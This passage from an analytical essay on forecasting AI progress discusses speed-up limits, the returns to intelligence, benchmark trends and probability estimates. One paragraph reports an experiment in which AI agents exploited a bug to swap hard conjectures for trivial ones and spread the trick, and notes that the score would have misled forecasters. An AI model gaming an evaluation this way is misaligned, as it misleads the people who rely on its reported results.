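| Harder research | Researchers have already made the easy discoveries | Far more AI researchers |
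| Abstraction | Systems trained on human writing can't form new concepts | Learning directly from the physical world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure superhuman ability well | Tests that AI systems write and monitor |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

Harder research is the friction most related to learnable structure, and Genewein and colleagues think it may be only a minor one. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could match the chip industry's 18-fold rise in researchers in about 15 months. They acknowledge that this covers only the thinking. AI researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

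The evaluation problem affects forecasts based on test scores. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it swap its problem for a trivial one, and other agents adopted the trick, although some tried to report it. A forecaster who saw only the number of solved problems would have thought the agents were getting better at mathematics.

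Genewein and colleagues put little weight on limits from complexity theory. They say these limits may be "quite vacuous" in practice because approximate answers often work well, as in chess. A theorem would be useful to a forecaster only if it showed that a problem is hard and has no good approximate solution. The only way to learn how good the approximations can get may be to find them and test them.

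Their argument doesn't apply to codebreaking, where a nearly correct answer is useless, or to fields where the evidence is missing.

### When part of a project can't go faster

A developer may need ten years to bring a new drug to market. Two of those years go to a trial in which patients have to take the drug long enough to show whether it works. AI can speed up everything except the trial. If f is the fraction of the time that can't be shortened, and the rest goes s times as fast, the total speed-up is

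1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

| How much faster the other work goes | Length of the project | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 years | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 2.8 years | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 2.08 years | 4.8 |
| Infinitely fast | 2 years | 5 |

If 20% of the time can't be shortened, the overall speed-up never exceeds five times. Doing the rest 100 times as fast instead of 10 times as fast saves less than nine months. An observer might conclude that the extra intelligence helped so little because the field had too little learnable structure, when the cause was the time that can't be shortened.

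This limits how soon one project can finish, but if AI makes the other work cheap, a company that can find enough patients could still run a hundred projects at once.

The fixed part may also shrink if early biological measurements predict later outcomes. If a blood test after one month reliably predicted how patients would do after two years, and regulators accepted it, the trial could be much shorter. But if later chance events determined the outcome, no early test could predict it. A lack of this kind of structure can therefore slow progress by keeping f high, even in a field where people continue to make discoveries.

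### How much more intelligence would achieve

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggested considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a system achieves by being smarter when everything else stays the same. He listed slow experiments, missing data, chaos, human institutions and the laws of physics as things that could limit those returns. He still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, because he thought intelligence would make it possible to get around many of these limits over time.

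Amodei accepts much of the argument for limits but disagrees about how large they are. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if at least 90% of the time research now takes can be shortened. In biology, that would probably require much faster trials as well as faster thinking.

Cowen expects much less. He told Patel that government, healthcare, education and nonprofits make up about half of the US economy, and that it might take 30 years before they suffer for failing to use AI well. He trusts AI experts to predict what the systems will be able to do, and people who study the spread of technology to predict how fast everyone else will use them. His acceptance of very powerful AI in 2026 is consistent with this.

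The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many practical tasks contain uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can remove. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction is useful because it is about a specific field and anyone can check it.

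Heylighen (2026) agrees with them in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that more compute helps greatly with well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems, but brings diminishing returns with societies, markets and the weather, because reliable information is scarce. For example, crime statistics can show roughly where crime is likely, but no system can predict who will commit which crime and when, because nobody records everyone's feelings and circumstances from moment to moment.

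Heylighen is right about individual crimes, but diminishing returns can still be worth having. AI has improved forecasts of the weather, which is one of his own examples. He also doubts that self-improvement can go far, since a system that works only on itself learns nothing new about the world. This objection is strong for medicine but much weaker for AI research, where the object of study is a computer program and every experiment produces new data about it.

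Economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski make the point about information more precisely in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), where they discuss questions that more data of the same kind can't answer. In a US election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. If you assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A poll a hundred times larger with the same response rate would leave the same range.

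Pollsters narrow the range by assuming that people who don't respond resemble those who do. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI will be better than people at choosing such assumptions, though they don't rule out an approach nobody has imagined yet. But the limit depends on the data available, and a more capable system could help by finding different data. For example, it could follow up with people who didn't respond, or compare past polls with election results.

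Other writers expect AI to far exceed human ability. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post, argues that an intelligence explosion is likely soon because AI systems have improved quickly on many tests and the amount of thinking they can do has grown hundreds of times faster than the human total. Forethought's estimate of the remaining room for improvement also supports this expectation. Both are good reasons to expect more capable systems, but neither shows how much the extra thinking would achieve in a field where evidence is scarce, so Amodei's question has to be asked separately for each field.

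### What the measurements show

Progress on AI tests has not slowed. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single scale. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and nearly 25 in the next 21.

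The meaning of a steady rise on such a scale is less clear. Ord gives the example of Elo, the rating system for chess players. A program that gains 50 points every year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by a third each year, which is exponential. Both descriptions are correct, so a forecaster who calls progress "linear" or "exponential" should say on what scale.

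METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system fails half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In May, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. If growth in the horizon now appears to slow, the first explanation to check is this shortage of long tasks.

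Ord points out that the horizon could become infinite without the system becoming infinitely intelligent. If a system makes mistakes at a constant rate, it fails at a one-hour task 16% of the time with a four-hour horizon, 8% with an eight-hour horizon, and 4% with a 16-hour horizon. An infinite horizon would mean only that it had stopped making mistakes on this type of task. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they don't measure ability in fields such as biology.

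The evidence on the speed of AI research is weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI is already speeding up the company's work, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In September the company estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the estimate. The share of code also doesn't measure speed. If programming took up 30% of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, research would go only 1.4 times as fast.

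Cunningham's condition for a self-sustaining loop is that each generation of AI, without human input, improves the next by more than the previous generation did. Current trends can't show whether AI meets this condition, because people still direct much of the work and companies keep adding compute. Genewein and colleagues say the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Anthropic says fully autonomous self-improvement hasn't happened yet and is not inevitable.

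Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that self-improvement would run into steeply rising difficulty. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the agents used a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Still, both findings are a reason not to infer the speed of research from scores on well-defined tests.

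### Finding the cause of a slowdown

Most of the delays that AI companies announced in 2026 were for safety reasons. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused the training of its latest models, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These delays don't suggest that the next model would have failed to improve on the last.

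A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the problem either. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on infrastructure and other long-term investments in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. A shortage of good training text may have made progress more expensive, but developers have partly replaced it with AI-generated data, and the best scores have kept rising.

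So there is no slowdown in measured ability for missing structure to explain. The flat results on research tasks are harder to interpret. Research may have less learnable structure than programming, the agents may lack good judgment, or the tests may be too crude to detect an improvement.

If scores did level off, a forecaster could narrow down the cause:

- If money or chips ran short, the growth of training compute would fall first, and scores later.
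- If data ran short, a new source of data would restore progress.
- If a company paused for safety, there would usually be an announcement, and unreleased models might still be improving.
- If a field lacked structure, progress there would stop for every company despite more compute and better data, while it continued in other fields.

Even the last pattern wouldn't be conclusive, because all the companies use similar methods and could share a weakness.

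### A probability and a date

The argument from missing structure is most useful to a forecaster when expressed as a probability. Suppose the milestone is AI systems that can do all of AI research without people. Before considering the argument, a forecaster might, for illustration, give it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and an 80% chance by the end of 2035. The forecaster then estimates the chance that missing structure would permanently block the milestone, and scales down both probabilities.

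| Chance of a permanent block | Milestone by end of 2030 | Milestone by end of 2035 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | End of 2030 |
| 10% | 45% | 72% | Late 2031 |
| 40% | 30% | 48% | After 2035 |

A 10% chance that the argument is right delays the date by which the milestone is 50% likely by only about 11 months. The main effect is on long-run forecasts, because the milestone can then never be more than 90% likely. Someone who takes the argument seriously but thinks it is probably wrong should hardly change a forecast for 2030. They would have to give it about a 50% chance of being right for it to be a reason to expect that the milestone won't be reached by 2035.

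The forecaster also needs to say when the limit would take effect, because a limit far above today's systems makes no difference until they get near it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If Forethought's 4 to 12 orders of magnitude apply to this kind of efficiency, the room for improvement would run out in 8 to 25 years, sometime between 2035 and the early 2050s. If AI made research ten times as fast, it would run out in 10 months to two and a half years.

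New evidence should change the probability, but usually not by much. If the 10% chance is spread evenly over ten years, two years of normal progress reduce it to about 8%. A year without progress is more informative, but a forecaster should also consider other causes. Suppose that in any given year there is a 4% chance that safety measures stop progress, 3% that shortages of money, chips or data do, 2% that current methods reach their limit, and 1% that machine learning runs out of structure. If progress then stopped, there would be only a one-in-ten chance that missing structure was the reason. Ruling out safety measures and shortages would raise that chance to one in three.

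The probability that missing structure or evidence will hold back progress should differ from forecast to forecast. For AI research, a low probability is reasonable because experiments are quick and scores are still rising. For an experimentally confirmed theory of quantum gravity by 2035, the probability that missing evidence will be an obstacle is very high, and a much more intelligent AI would barely reduce it. A forecast of economic growth depends on so many fields that missing structure in any one of them should change it very little.
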